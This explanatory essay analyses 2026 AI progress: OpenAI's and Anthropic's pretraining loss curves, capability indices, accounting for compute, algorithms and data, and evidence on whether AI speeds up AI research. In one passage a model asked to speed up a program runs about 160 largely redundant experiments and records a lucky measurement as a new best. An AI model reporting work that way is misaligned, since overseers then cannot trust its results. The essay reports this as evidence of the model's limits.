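Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it, and notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large.

A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens and so a higher loss per token. Without a correction, the models from GPT-4o onward would look worse compared with GPT-4 than they were, which would hide real progress in 2024 and 2025. The missing correction would flatten the early part of the curve but wouldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

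Even a large correction probably wouldn't remove the break. Suppose that o200k cuts OpenAI's code into 10% fewer tokens. On the old scale, a loss of 0.89 just before the break becomes 0.80. Spread over three years, that 0.09 difference adds about 0.03 a year to the early slope, raising it to about 0.05, while the later slope shrinks by a tenth to 0.14. The slope ratio falls from 7 to a little under 3.

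OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out data, but random noise is unlikely to explain the fall in loss of about 0.15 since GPT-5.2. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over just 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.02. The true error would be larger because tokens in the same file resemble each other, but all the models are tested on the same text, so much of the error cancels when we compare them.

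A small sample of one company's code could still be unrepresentative. Newer models train more heavily on code, so loss on code might fall faster than loss on other text. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from choices such as how much code to include. If AI models wrote some of the test code, later models trained on similar output might predict it unusually well. More recent training data also contains more information about the software libraries that the test code uses.

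Ivanov's results make the first of these worries less serious. He measured loss on code, web text and miscellaneous material for 19 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and corrected for their tokenizers. Every text was newer than all the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which he used. These were not OpenAI's models, so the check is indirect. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing loss per character on several kinds of new text.

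### Faster progress in algorithms

OpenAI may also be finding better training methods faster than before, perhaps because AI now does part of the research. In that case, the loss at a given amount of compute would keep falling instead of dropping once.

Pachocki's own forecast is slight evidence against AI-accelerated research being the main cause of the 2026 break. He writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to what AI has produced in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If he thought AI had already transformed pretraining research in early 2026, he would probably not put the avalanche in the future. But smaller improvements could have sped up well before any fundamental ones.

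The next models should help distinguish between the explanations. The table projects one year ahead from a base model with a loss of 0.76.

| Explanation | Best loss a year later | What other data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | About 0.72, if the pace returns to its average since GPT-4 | Larger training runs and a one-time gain in efficiency account for the fall in 2026 |
| Measurement fault | No clear prediction | The break shrinks on other kinds of text or in loss per character |
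| Faster algorithms | About 0.60, if the new slope lasts | Each new model needs less compute to reach a given loss, and these gains keep coming quickly |

OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 allows an earlier test. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, a model would enter that window about five months after the model at 0.76, compared with about a year and a half if loss falls by 0.04 a year. A decline slower than 0.156 a year would not rule out faster research, because the curve must flatten as loss nears its floor, and nobody outside OpenAI knows where that floor is for this code.

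The internal model is an early result, and it extends the fall in loss beyond GPT-6.2 Astra. However, gw's series of larger runs would also produce a few more good models before the backlog ran out. OpenAI's chart plots some models by release date and others by testing date, so an internal model may also appear earlier in its life than the public ones, which would make the latest part of the curve look steeper.

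Raschka asks for a chart of loss against training compute instead of time, which is probably the most useful chart still missing. If the 2026 models lie on the line set by earlier models, OpenAI only used more compute to train them. If they lie below it, the methods improved, and the spacing of later models would show whether that happened once or is continuing.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Some of the difference may come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels can't be compared directly.

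The comparison with Anthropic is the best evidence so far on the backlog explanation, and it supports that explanation only in part. Anthropic had no long stall in its loss and shows no comparably sharp break, which suggests that much of OpenAI's sevenfold ratio reflects catching up. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in the same year. Both companies may have trained much larger models in 2026 or found better methods more quickly. Anthropic's acceleration is also hard to see on a chart, so it could be noise.

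Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, presented the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he is more doubtful about Pachocki's proposal to use it for safety limits. Under that proposal, each company would commit not to train past a certain loss until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

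Kaplan's main difficulty is that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability, including on the ECI, with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the argument that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also spend the wait finding better training methods, then use them all once they were free to continue. The result would look much like the break that gw attributes to OpenAI's backlog.

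### Why the capability indices show no break in 2026

If base models suddenly improve much faster, we would expect the finished models to as well. METR expected something like this because loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. But according to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own combined measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

OpenAI's pretraining loss and its ECI scores changed pace at different times. Epoch AI found a 2024 bend in the industry's ECI frontier, which nostalgebraist traced to OpenAI. That bend came in the middle of a long period when the loss of OpenAI's main models hardly moved. When the loss finally dropped in 2026, the ECI trend continued much as before.

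GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, are the clearest example of how much pretraining loss and capability can diverge. Lorica notes that their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. That 22-point difference is more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov estimated how common such gains are using 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model, and it accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that gain (35% to 75%)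 didn't depend on lower loss. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. That is uncertain, because a company under a cap would shift its effort to improvements the cap didn't restrict.

This explains how the ECI could rise quickly in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss was flat, but it makes 2026 harder to explain. If the gains from reinforcement learning had continued at the same rate and better base models had added to them, the ECI should have bent upward. Either the gains from reinforcement learning slowed just as loss began to fall, or the lower loss has done little to raise the ECI so far, or the bend has happened and the scores don't show it yet.

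On December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a hypothesis to explain the break. They published it as a research note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports and not necessarily the view of the whole organization. They suggest that models differ both in the quality of their base model and in how well they use additional output tokens. One model may turn a long stretch of written reasoning into a correct answer, while another with an equally good base model rambles or repeats itself. The ECI and the MCI let models write as much as is useful, so better use of tokens can raise both scores while loss barely changes. According to the note, the balance between the two factors has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

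Suppose OpenAI gained 14 ECI points in 2025, 2 from better base models and 12 from better use of output. Suppose it gained another 14 in 2026, but with 9 from better base models and 5 from better use of output. The ECI would follow a straight line through both years, while the loss curve would bend sharply.

The weak point of this example is that the two changes have to cancel. Some cancellation would be expected if the company moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, because progress from reinforcement learning would slow as progress from pretraining sped up. But the total would not necessarily stay so close to the old trend.

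The discrepancy between the loss and the ECI may also be smaller than it seems, because the steep part of the loss curve is short and only a few of OpenAI's ECI scores come from models of that period. The latest of these scores, GPT-6.2 Astra's 174 in November, was about 6 points above the trend for reasoning models. If later models stay at least that far above the trend, the ECI will have bent too, some months after the loss did. Such a delay would be natural if OpenAI needed time to adapt its post-training to much stronger base models.

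Researchers could test METR's hypothesis without waiting for new models by running the same OpenAI models on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output, then raising the limit in steps. If the hypothesis is right, scores under the tightest limit should follow loss fairly closely, with little progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and a clear bend in 2026. The straight line should return only as the limit rises. If the scores show no bend in 2026 even when models must answer at once, a difference in how well the models use long outputs can't explain why the benchmark trend is straight.

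## Accounting for compute, algorithms, data and post-training

The mismatch between OpenAI's loss and its benchmark scores suggests that the company was improving its models in more than one way. Analysts try to separate such causes by measuring the inputs they can observe, chiefly computing power, subtracting what those inputs should have contributed, and calling the remainder algorithmic progress. Economists do much the same when they attribute to productivity any growth in output that extra workers and machines don't account for. Both methods have the same weakness. The remainder includes the effects of everything nobody measured, such as better data, as well as any measurement errors.

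### Doing the subtraction

Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its two parts add up if we count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

growth of effective compute = growth of compute + growth of efficiency

In an invented example, a company's training compute grows 4-fold a year (0.60 orders of magnitude) and its efficiency grows 3-fold (0.48), so effective compute grows 12-fold (1.08). Twice that pace would be 2.16 orders of magnitude, or 144-fold, a year. If compute still grows 4-fold, efficiency must grow 36-fold, which is 1.56 orders of magnitude instead of 0.48, or about 3.3 times as fast.

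If efficiency supplied a share s of the earlier growth, it must grow 1 + 1/s times as fast as before to double the total growth rate. The share in the example is 44%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a personal guess of 60% or 80% for the industry, which would lower the required speedup to 2.7 or 2.3. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3.

The same arithmetic converts a measured slope ratio into an estimate of how much faster algorithmic efficiency grew. With the example's growth rates and no change in compute growth, METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic implies that efficiency grew about 3 times as fast as before. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 becomes 2.1 to 5.1, so the efficiency estimate is very uncertain, more so than the slope ratio itself.

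All this assumes that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of index points before and after the bend, which is hard to check because nobody observes effective compute directly. Researchers used to infer it from loss, but loss doesn't capture what post-training adds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) instead defined effective compute through a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the relative economic value of two models. That definition is good enough for a survey question, but it can't be used to measure effective compute because the panel doesn't exist.

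### How fast algorithms improved in the past

To show that algorithms are improving faster, we need an estimate of how fast they improved before. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to published results from many language models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), that estimate implies a gain of roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year.

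That figure may be too high. The developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, so a statistical fit can wrongly attribute an effect of scale to algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could shrink the total about tenfold. The yearly gain would then be about 2-fold.

The difference between 2 and 2.5 matters for the accounting. If compute grows 4-fold a year, doubling the rate of total progress requires efficiency to grow 3.5 times as fast as the higher figure, or 4 times as fast as the lower one. Both figures are averages over an eleven-year period that ended before either bend, so they can't show how fast any one company was improving its methods in 2024 or 2025.

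### What each cause should look like

The candidate causes differ in how long their effects last and in the other data they should disturb.

| Cause | Expected shape | Trace outside the capability plot |
|---|---|---|
| One unusually large training run | Jump | Compute well above the company's own trend, and lower loss |
| Faster growth of compute | Bend that lasts as long as the faster growth | Chip supply and spending rise faster too |
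| Better architecture or training method | Jump for each discovery, lasting bend if discoveries keep coming faster | Less compute needed to reach a given loss |
| Better or synthetic data | Jump, or a temporary bend while new sources last | Largest gains in the subjects the data cover |
| Scaled-up reinforcement learning | Temporary bend | Higher benchmark scores with little change in loss |
| More computation per answer | Jump, then a temporary bend | Gains shrink when answers must be short |
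| Learning from a stronger model | Temporary bend in smaller or trailing models | Small models close in on large ones |

Of these, only faster growth of compute and a higher rate of discovery can easily keep a trend steeper for many years. AI systems that do research would affect the trend mainly by raising the rate of discovery.

### Larger training runs and METR's finding on compute

A company that makes one very large training run may only be bringing forward its future growth in compute. If its compute normally grows 4-fold a year and it makes a run 16 times larger than the previous year's, it gets a year ahead of schedule. It probably can't afford a still larger run the next year, so until its normal growth would have reached that size, the frontier can rise only through better methods. Todd lists such a run as one possible explanation for Claude Mythos Preview, along with a fluke and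 a company catching up.

The size of the Mythos training run is a matter of guesswork. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that the model took around 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, are about a fifth of that. According to a comment on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, the raw compute of the largest training systems has risen about 12-fold every two years since 2022, or 3.5-fold a year. A 5-fold rise in one year would put Mythos only three or four months ahead of that trend. But even if the run was ordinary for the industry, it could still have been a big step up from Anthropic's own earlier runs, which are the relevant comparison.

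The evidence is better for the lasting part of Anthropic's bend. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this part, and *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) says that the growth did not speed up at all. METR was in a position to know because, according to its own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, it had access to metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning and to the training compute in each domain.

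A compute-driven doubling would also be very hard to miss. In the invented example, training compute would have to grow 48-fold a year instead of 4-fold, with efficiency still growing 3-fold. After one year the company would be using 12 times as much compute as it had planned, which it would notice even if METR's figures were off by half.

But the finding doesn't rule out a jump from one large run, and it allows for other explanations too. A company with a constant supply of chips can move them from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where they may raise benchmark scores more. Companies also use chips for experiments, and Davidson leaves open the possibility that hiring sped up or that compute for experiments grew faster, either of which would let Anthropic find better methods sooner without help from AI.

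### Better methods and better data

A better training method usually produces a jump, because a company gets the gain once, when it applies the method to its next base model. Anthropic gives roughly this explanation for Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* reproduces a passage in which the company says it interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details are sensitive.

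Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion because of its own rules. But it gave external reviewers more detail, and the explanation is plausible because the models that could have helped with Mythos were at least a generation older. OpenAI's recovery in pretraining may be similar, if gw is right that two years of delayed work reached its models at the same time.

Improvements in data are harder to trace, and most accounts count them as algorithmic progress. AI companies reportedly spend billions of dollars on material that people write for training, such as mathematicians' full worked solutions, which teach a model more than old forum arguments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that theoretical work often attributes the way models improve with scale mainly to properties of the data. If that is right, a good part of what analysts call algorithmic progress could come from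 better data.

A company that hires mathematicians to write solutions gets a mostly one-time benefit. To keep its trend steeper, it would have to keep expanding the effort, and the supply of mathematicians is limited. Synthetic data, which AI models write, avoid this limit when a program can check the answers, because the company can generate as many solutions as its chips allow and keep the correct ones. Producing data this way is another use of compute, so it isn't obvious whether to count the resulting gains under data or compute.

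No large company publishes enough about its training data for anyone to link a change in the data to a bend. Better data could explain the uneven gains across subjects, but reinforcement learning could explain them equally well, because companies use both mostly on programming and mathematics.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning is the usual explanation for the bend of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* says only that the bend roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and more focus on reinforcement learning. The evidence goes beyond timing, since the gains were large while the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, companies had made little progress in scaling up pretraining, apart from the tenfold increase for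 GPT-4.5, and instead applied reinforcement learning to their existing base models, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5.

The breakpoint on the ECI came too early to fit this explanation well, and the same may be true of the time horizon. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* resamples the time-horizon record and finds a median breakpoint in late April 2024, with 95% of the breakpoints before mid-May, months before the first reasoning models. But Epoch's fit to the time horizon put the break in October, so the dates are too imprecise to rule reinforcement learning in or out.

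A bend from reinforcement learning should be temporary, because the share of training compute used for it can't keep rising. A company that uses 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount very quickly without buying many chips. If it multiplies the amount by 16 each year while its total training compute grows 4-fold, the share rises from 1% to 4%, 16% and then 64%. Continuing for a fourth year would take more compute than the company has. From then on, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total, and its contribution to the slope falls.

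*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, used this reasoning to predict that the time horizon would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update implied the same growth as the post had reported, so growth had not slowed by then. It could still slow in 2027, or companies may have found ways to get more from each unit of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make use of long written reasoning, so the compute used on each answer becomes another cause of improvement. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in compute per answer typically raises a model's score from about 20% to about 80%. In OpenAI's early charts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score only half as much as a tenfold increase in compute per answer, so the same improvement would take a ten-thousandfold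 increase. Part of the gain from reasoning models probably came from using more compute on every answer, which the training made worthwhile.

A developer can get some of this gain immediately by letting a finished model think for longer, which produces a jump in scores. The trend stays steeper while the compute used per answer keeps growing quickly, and flattens when users are no longer willing to pay or wait. Training compute doesn't include the compute used to answer, so an analysis that counts only training will attribute the gain to better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, compute per answer and the length of the reasoning all grew together. Release dates and scores alone therefore can't show how much each contributed.

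### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can make a company's smaller models improve faster than its large ones for a while. It also makes the company's methods look more efficient than they are. Suppose a large model takes 100 units of compute to train, and a small model trained on its outputs takes 10. If the small model matches an older one that took 50, efficiency appears to have risen fivefold. But the small model could not have been so good without the large one. Counting the compute for both gives 110 units, more than twice what the older model used. The right figure is somewhere in between, since the large model has other uses.

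Distillation can therefore bend the trend upward for a trailing company or a smaller family of models, until the student model comes close to its teacher, as Opus may have done with Mythos. Distillation explains much less about the leading model, which has no better public model to learn from, though its developer may have a stronger unreleased one.

### Whether Anthropic's bend is OpenAI's bend, a year late

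nostalgebraist concludes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's records that if each company sped up once, about a year apart and by a similar factor, Anthropic's bend may not need a new cause. Nobody credits AI coding agents with OpenAI's earlier bend, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

A delay of about a year would not be unusual. According to a comment on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Anthropic took a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI on ordinary chatbots, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google took more than two years.

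The argument also fits the fact that both companies have AI assistance. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reasons that GPT-6.2 isn't far behind Claude Opus 5.5, so if AI help had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a similar speedup. The table gives a rough check using Epoch's public scores for the first and last record-setters of each period. Its last row ends with the score of 174 that both companies reached in November 2026.

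| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models | o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 |
| Gain over the company's previous best | 7.6 points | 7.5 points |
| Pace from then until autumn 2025 | 13 points a year | 9 points a year |
| Pace from autumn 2025 to November 2026 | 21 points a year | 24 points a year |

The second row is a problem for the simplest form of the late-arrival argument. Anthropic had its first reasoning model in February 2025, five months after OpenAI's and about eight months before Anthropic's bend, and the gain was almost exactly as large as OpenAI's. A defender of the argument could still reply that Anthropic's early reinforcement learning was small in scale and that the large-scale version followed in the autumn. nostalgebraist does refer to large-scale reinforcement learning, so this is a fair reply, but it needs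 evidence that Anthropic expanded its reinforcement learning then.

The last two rows suggest that OpenAI also sped up after autumn 2025, which a delay at Anthropic can't explain. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because OpenAI's ratio drops from about 1.7 to 1.3 if the dividing line is GPT-5 in August instead of GPT-5 Pro in October. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI's best score was still 161.7, a gain of only about 12 points a year since GPT-5, so the whole speedup depends on the GPT-6 models of autumn 2026.

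Cotra's summary of METR's findings offers a better reply, which accepts part of nostalgebraist's argument. Cotra suggests that the pace may have picked up for a mix of reasons at first, but that AI assistance is now probably the large majority of the reason it is still fast. METR thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025, and a delayed gain from reinforcement learning would be one such factor. nostalgebraist could therefore be right about what started the bend but wrong about why it has continued.

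A year of faster progress proves little by itself, because OpenAI's bend lasted well over a year and a late copy of it at Anthropic would not have ended yet. The reply is persuasive because METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and could check whether the company had suddenly expanded that training. However, METR's reasons for giving AI the larger share are redacted. Readers who trust METR should probably treat late arrival as a partial explanation of the faster pace in 2025. Other readers would need to know how fast Anthropic's compute for reinforcement learning grew in 2025 and 2026, which the company hasn't published.

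### Why the shares depend on how one counts

Even someone with complete access to a company's records could not always determine what share of its progress came from algorithms. Subtracting compute's contribution from total progress gives that share only if a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, but some methods help large models much more than small ones.

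When a method helps larger models more, its share of the credit for progress can depend on whether it was adopted before or after compute increased, even if the final model is the same. For example, a hypothetical method might give no advantage for a model trained with 1 unit of compute, a 2.5-fold advantage at 100 units and a 6.3-fold advantage at 10,000. If a company adopts it and increases its compute from 1 unit to 10,000, effective compute rises 63,000-fold, or 4.8 orders of magnitude. If the company increases compute first, compute gets credit for 4.0 of those orders of magnitude and the method for 0.8, or 17% of the total. If it adopts the method first, the method gets no credit because it produces no gain until compute increases.

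Researchers disagree about how common such methods are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for them in some versions of its statistical model and found the effect negligible. A version in which algorithms improved only in this way predicted held-out results about as well as one with no algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead trained models to test the most important historical case, the move from LSTMs (older networks that read text one token at a time) to the transformers that companies use today. It found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Training both designs is a more direct test than fitting a curve to scattered past results, but researchers can do it only with models far smaller than frontier models.

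The second paper also measured how improvements combine, by removing them one at a time or together. The combined gain can be smaller than the product of the separate gains. If two methods each double efficiency alone but only triple it together, each looks like a 2-fold gain when added first and a 1.5-fold gain when added second. The measured rate of progress also depended on which older algorithm the researchers used as their reference. There is therefore no single historical rate to compare a new one against, and two careful analysts could disagree about whether algorithmic progress has sped up without either making a mistake.

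Reinforcement learning is a practical example of the same difficulty. It gave companies a profitable new use for chips when larger pretraining runs were disappointing. The chips would have added less without the new method, which would itself have had little practical effect without the chips. Anyone assigning each a percentage of the gain has to choose which to remove first in the comparison, and that choice affects the percentages.

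Analysts can ask the narrower question of how much slower progress would have been over a given period if one input had grown at its old rate and everything else had stayed the same. METR's finding on compute answers a question of this kind, but the answer may not hold for later years. Davidson notes that if many new algorithms work only at larger scales, algorithmic progress could slow a great deal once training compute stops growing, however much research labor a company has.

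## Is AI speeding up AI research? Surveys, trials, interviews and models

Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the lasting part of Anthropic's bend, so the company has probably been finding better methods faster than before. AI systems that write code and run experiments are an obvious possible reason. Anthropic considered that explanation in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored above the company's trend, and concluded that AI had not doubled its pace. It gave four reasons:

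- The people behind the advances in Mythos Preview said they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview can only reflect help from earlier models, because the new model had not yet helped to build a successor.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but such a gain doesn't carry over one for one to research progress.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

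### How well the reasons hold up

The staff were probably right about where the ideas came from, but knowing who made an advance doesn't tell us how much later it would have come without AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. If one of the extra experiments succeeds, the idea is still a person's, so an interviewer who asks about the idea will hear little about AI.

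The point about timing is correct, but it isn't reassuring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the argument backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked separately whether AI had already dramatically sped up research while Anthropic was developing the model and whether using the model would do so now. A trend's slope can help answer only the first question, but the second matters more because Anthropic wants its threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop.

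Anthropic checked only the claims that credited the model with a lot, and it acknowledged that this introduced bias. Such checks can only lower the total, because nobody looked for contributions that staff had missed. In some cases, the model had not made a discovery but had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified. That is less impressive, but it could still speed up a laboratory considerably if implementation had been holding people back. According to Bot Mutiny, METR still found in November that AI could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. METR nevertheless judged AI to be the main cause of the faster pace. The modest size of AI's independent contributions is therefore weak evidence against a large speedup.

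A similar gap affects the evidence that weighed most in Anthropic's decision. Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's senior researchers, but a company can speed up a great deal while still needing all its researchers. The examples of the model falling short are convincing. When asked to make a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility of a large speedup without replacement. Anthropic did address this possibility in the April system card, but judged it unlikely because so much talent and compute was already going into better models.

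That leaves the separate questions of whether the fourfold productivity gain was real and how much faster overall progress would be if it was.

### What "four times as productive" could mean

Suppose a researcher spends one hour thinking and one hour coding, and AI then makes the coding ten times as fast. The same work now takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, so she is about 1.8 times as fast. If she keeps coding for the full hour, her two hours of work would have taken eleven without AI, one for thinking and ten for coding, so she could also report a speedup of 5.5. The true gain depends on how much the additional code is worth.

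Redwood Research distinguishes several such measures. The most useful for forecasting is serial labor acceleration. A value of 4 means that AI is worth as much to the company as having no AI but having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Having four times as many employees would be worth much less, because people have to coordinate and some work can't be divided. Below, "researcher uplift" means this measure unless stated otherwise.

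Redwood Research guessed in April that Anthropic's researcher uplift was about 1.55 and thought a true value of 4 was very unlikely. Anthropic had not published the question it asked its staff.

### What people report

Anthropic has repeatedly surveyed its staff, usually in small numbers. The LessWrong user wunan cites an earlier system card in which power users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. METR thought the survey in the February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

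The fourfold figure in April was the geometric mean of widely scattered answers to what METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

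By October 2026, staff who answered informal Slack polls with emoji were reporting a much larger speedup from the company's strongest internal model, about 12-fold on average. According to Brinsa, METR treated this as very loose evidence.

METR's own, more careful survey ran from February to April 2026 and covered 349 technical workers, most of them outside the leading AI companies. It asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ, as when someone uses AI to build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians on three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of those questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

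Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents who gave at least two answers of 10 or more. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew that people misjudge such gains, gave lower answers than any other group, though they may have overcorrected. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

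If respondents always exaggerated by the same factor, an increase from 4 to 12 in about seven months would mean that true uplift had tripled, whatever its level. But the April and October polls concerned different models and probably used different questions, so they are only suggestive evidence of a tripling. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may find it easier to judge the value of a colleague's work.

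### What happened in controlled trials

The best-known evidence for distrusting self-reports is a trial METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

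The slowdown is out of date, because the models of that period were far weaker. The misjudgment is still relevant, but it is too small to explain away the newer reports. If the developers thought tasks took 20% less time when they took 19% more, they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Someone who exaggerated by the same factor and reported an uplift of 4 would have a true uplift of 2.7. People may exaggerate more when the gains are larger, or less when they have more experience with the tools.

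METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with a slow method. METR thinks the estimates are likely a lower bound.

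A newer trial design lets every participant use AI. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released about four months later. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result achieved with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup.

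This is the most direct evidence so far that newer models help researchers more, but it measures the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain from AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. The task is also well suited to AI, because anyone can time the script and see whether a change worked. The measured speedup also depends on how quickly the results stopped improving. If people with Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after their fifth hour, a slightly better model could match their final result in little more than half the time.

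### Counting code and discoveries

Records of what people produce avoid the problem of faulty self-assessment. In a July 2026 analysis, METR researcher Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa treated research output as a product of code and everything else:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

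Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at half because most people he asked found that reasonable. If AI helped only with code, eight times as much code would then make output 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as large. With a share of 30%, output would be 1.9 times as large, and with 70% it would be 4.3 times as large.

Uplift, however, depends little on whether code can replace other work. If the two were strong complements, so that additional code was of little use without more thinking, researchers would spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast, which would free up enough time for thinking that uplift would still be 2.75. If code were instead a good substitute for other work, researchers would code nearly all day. A coding speedup of only 4.2 would then account for the same volume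 of code, and uplift would be 3.07.

The more serious doubts are about the code itself. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines on comparable tasks. Dividing by the middle of that range, 1.83, reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the code may have little value, and staff may write it because it's fun. On the other hand, the calculation assumes AI doesn't help with reading, planning or analysis. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

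The timing of the increase is probably more informative than its size. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In the simple model above, those volumes correspond to uplifts of about 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. Kwa argues that AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, so code being more verbose when AI writes it can explain little of the later growth.

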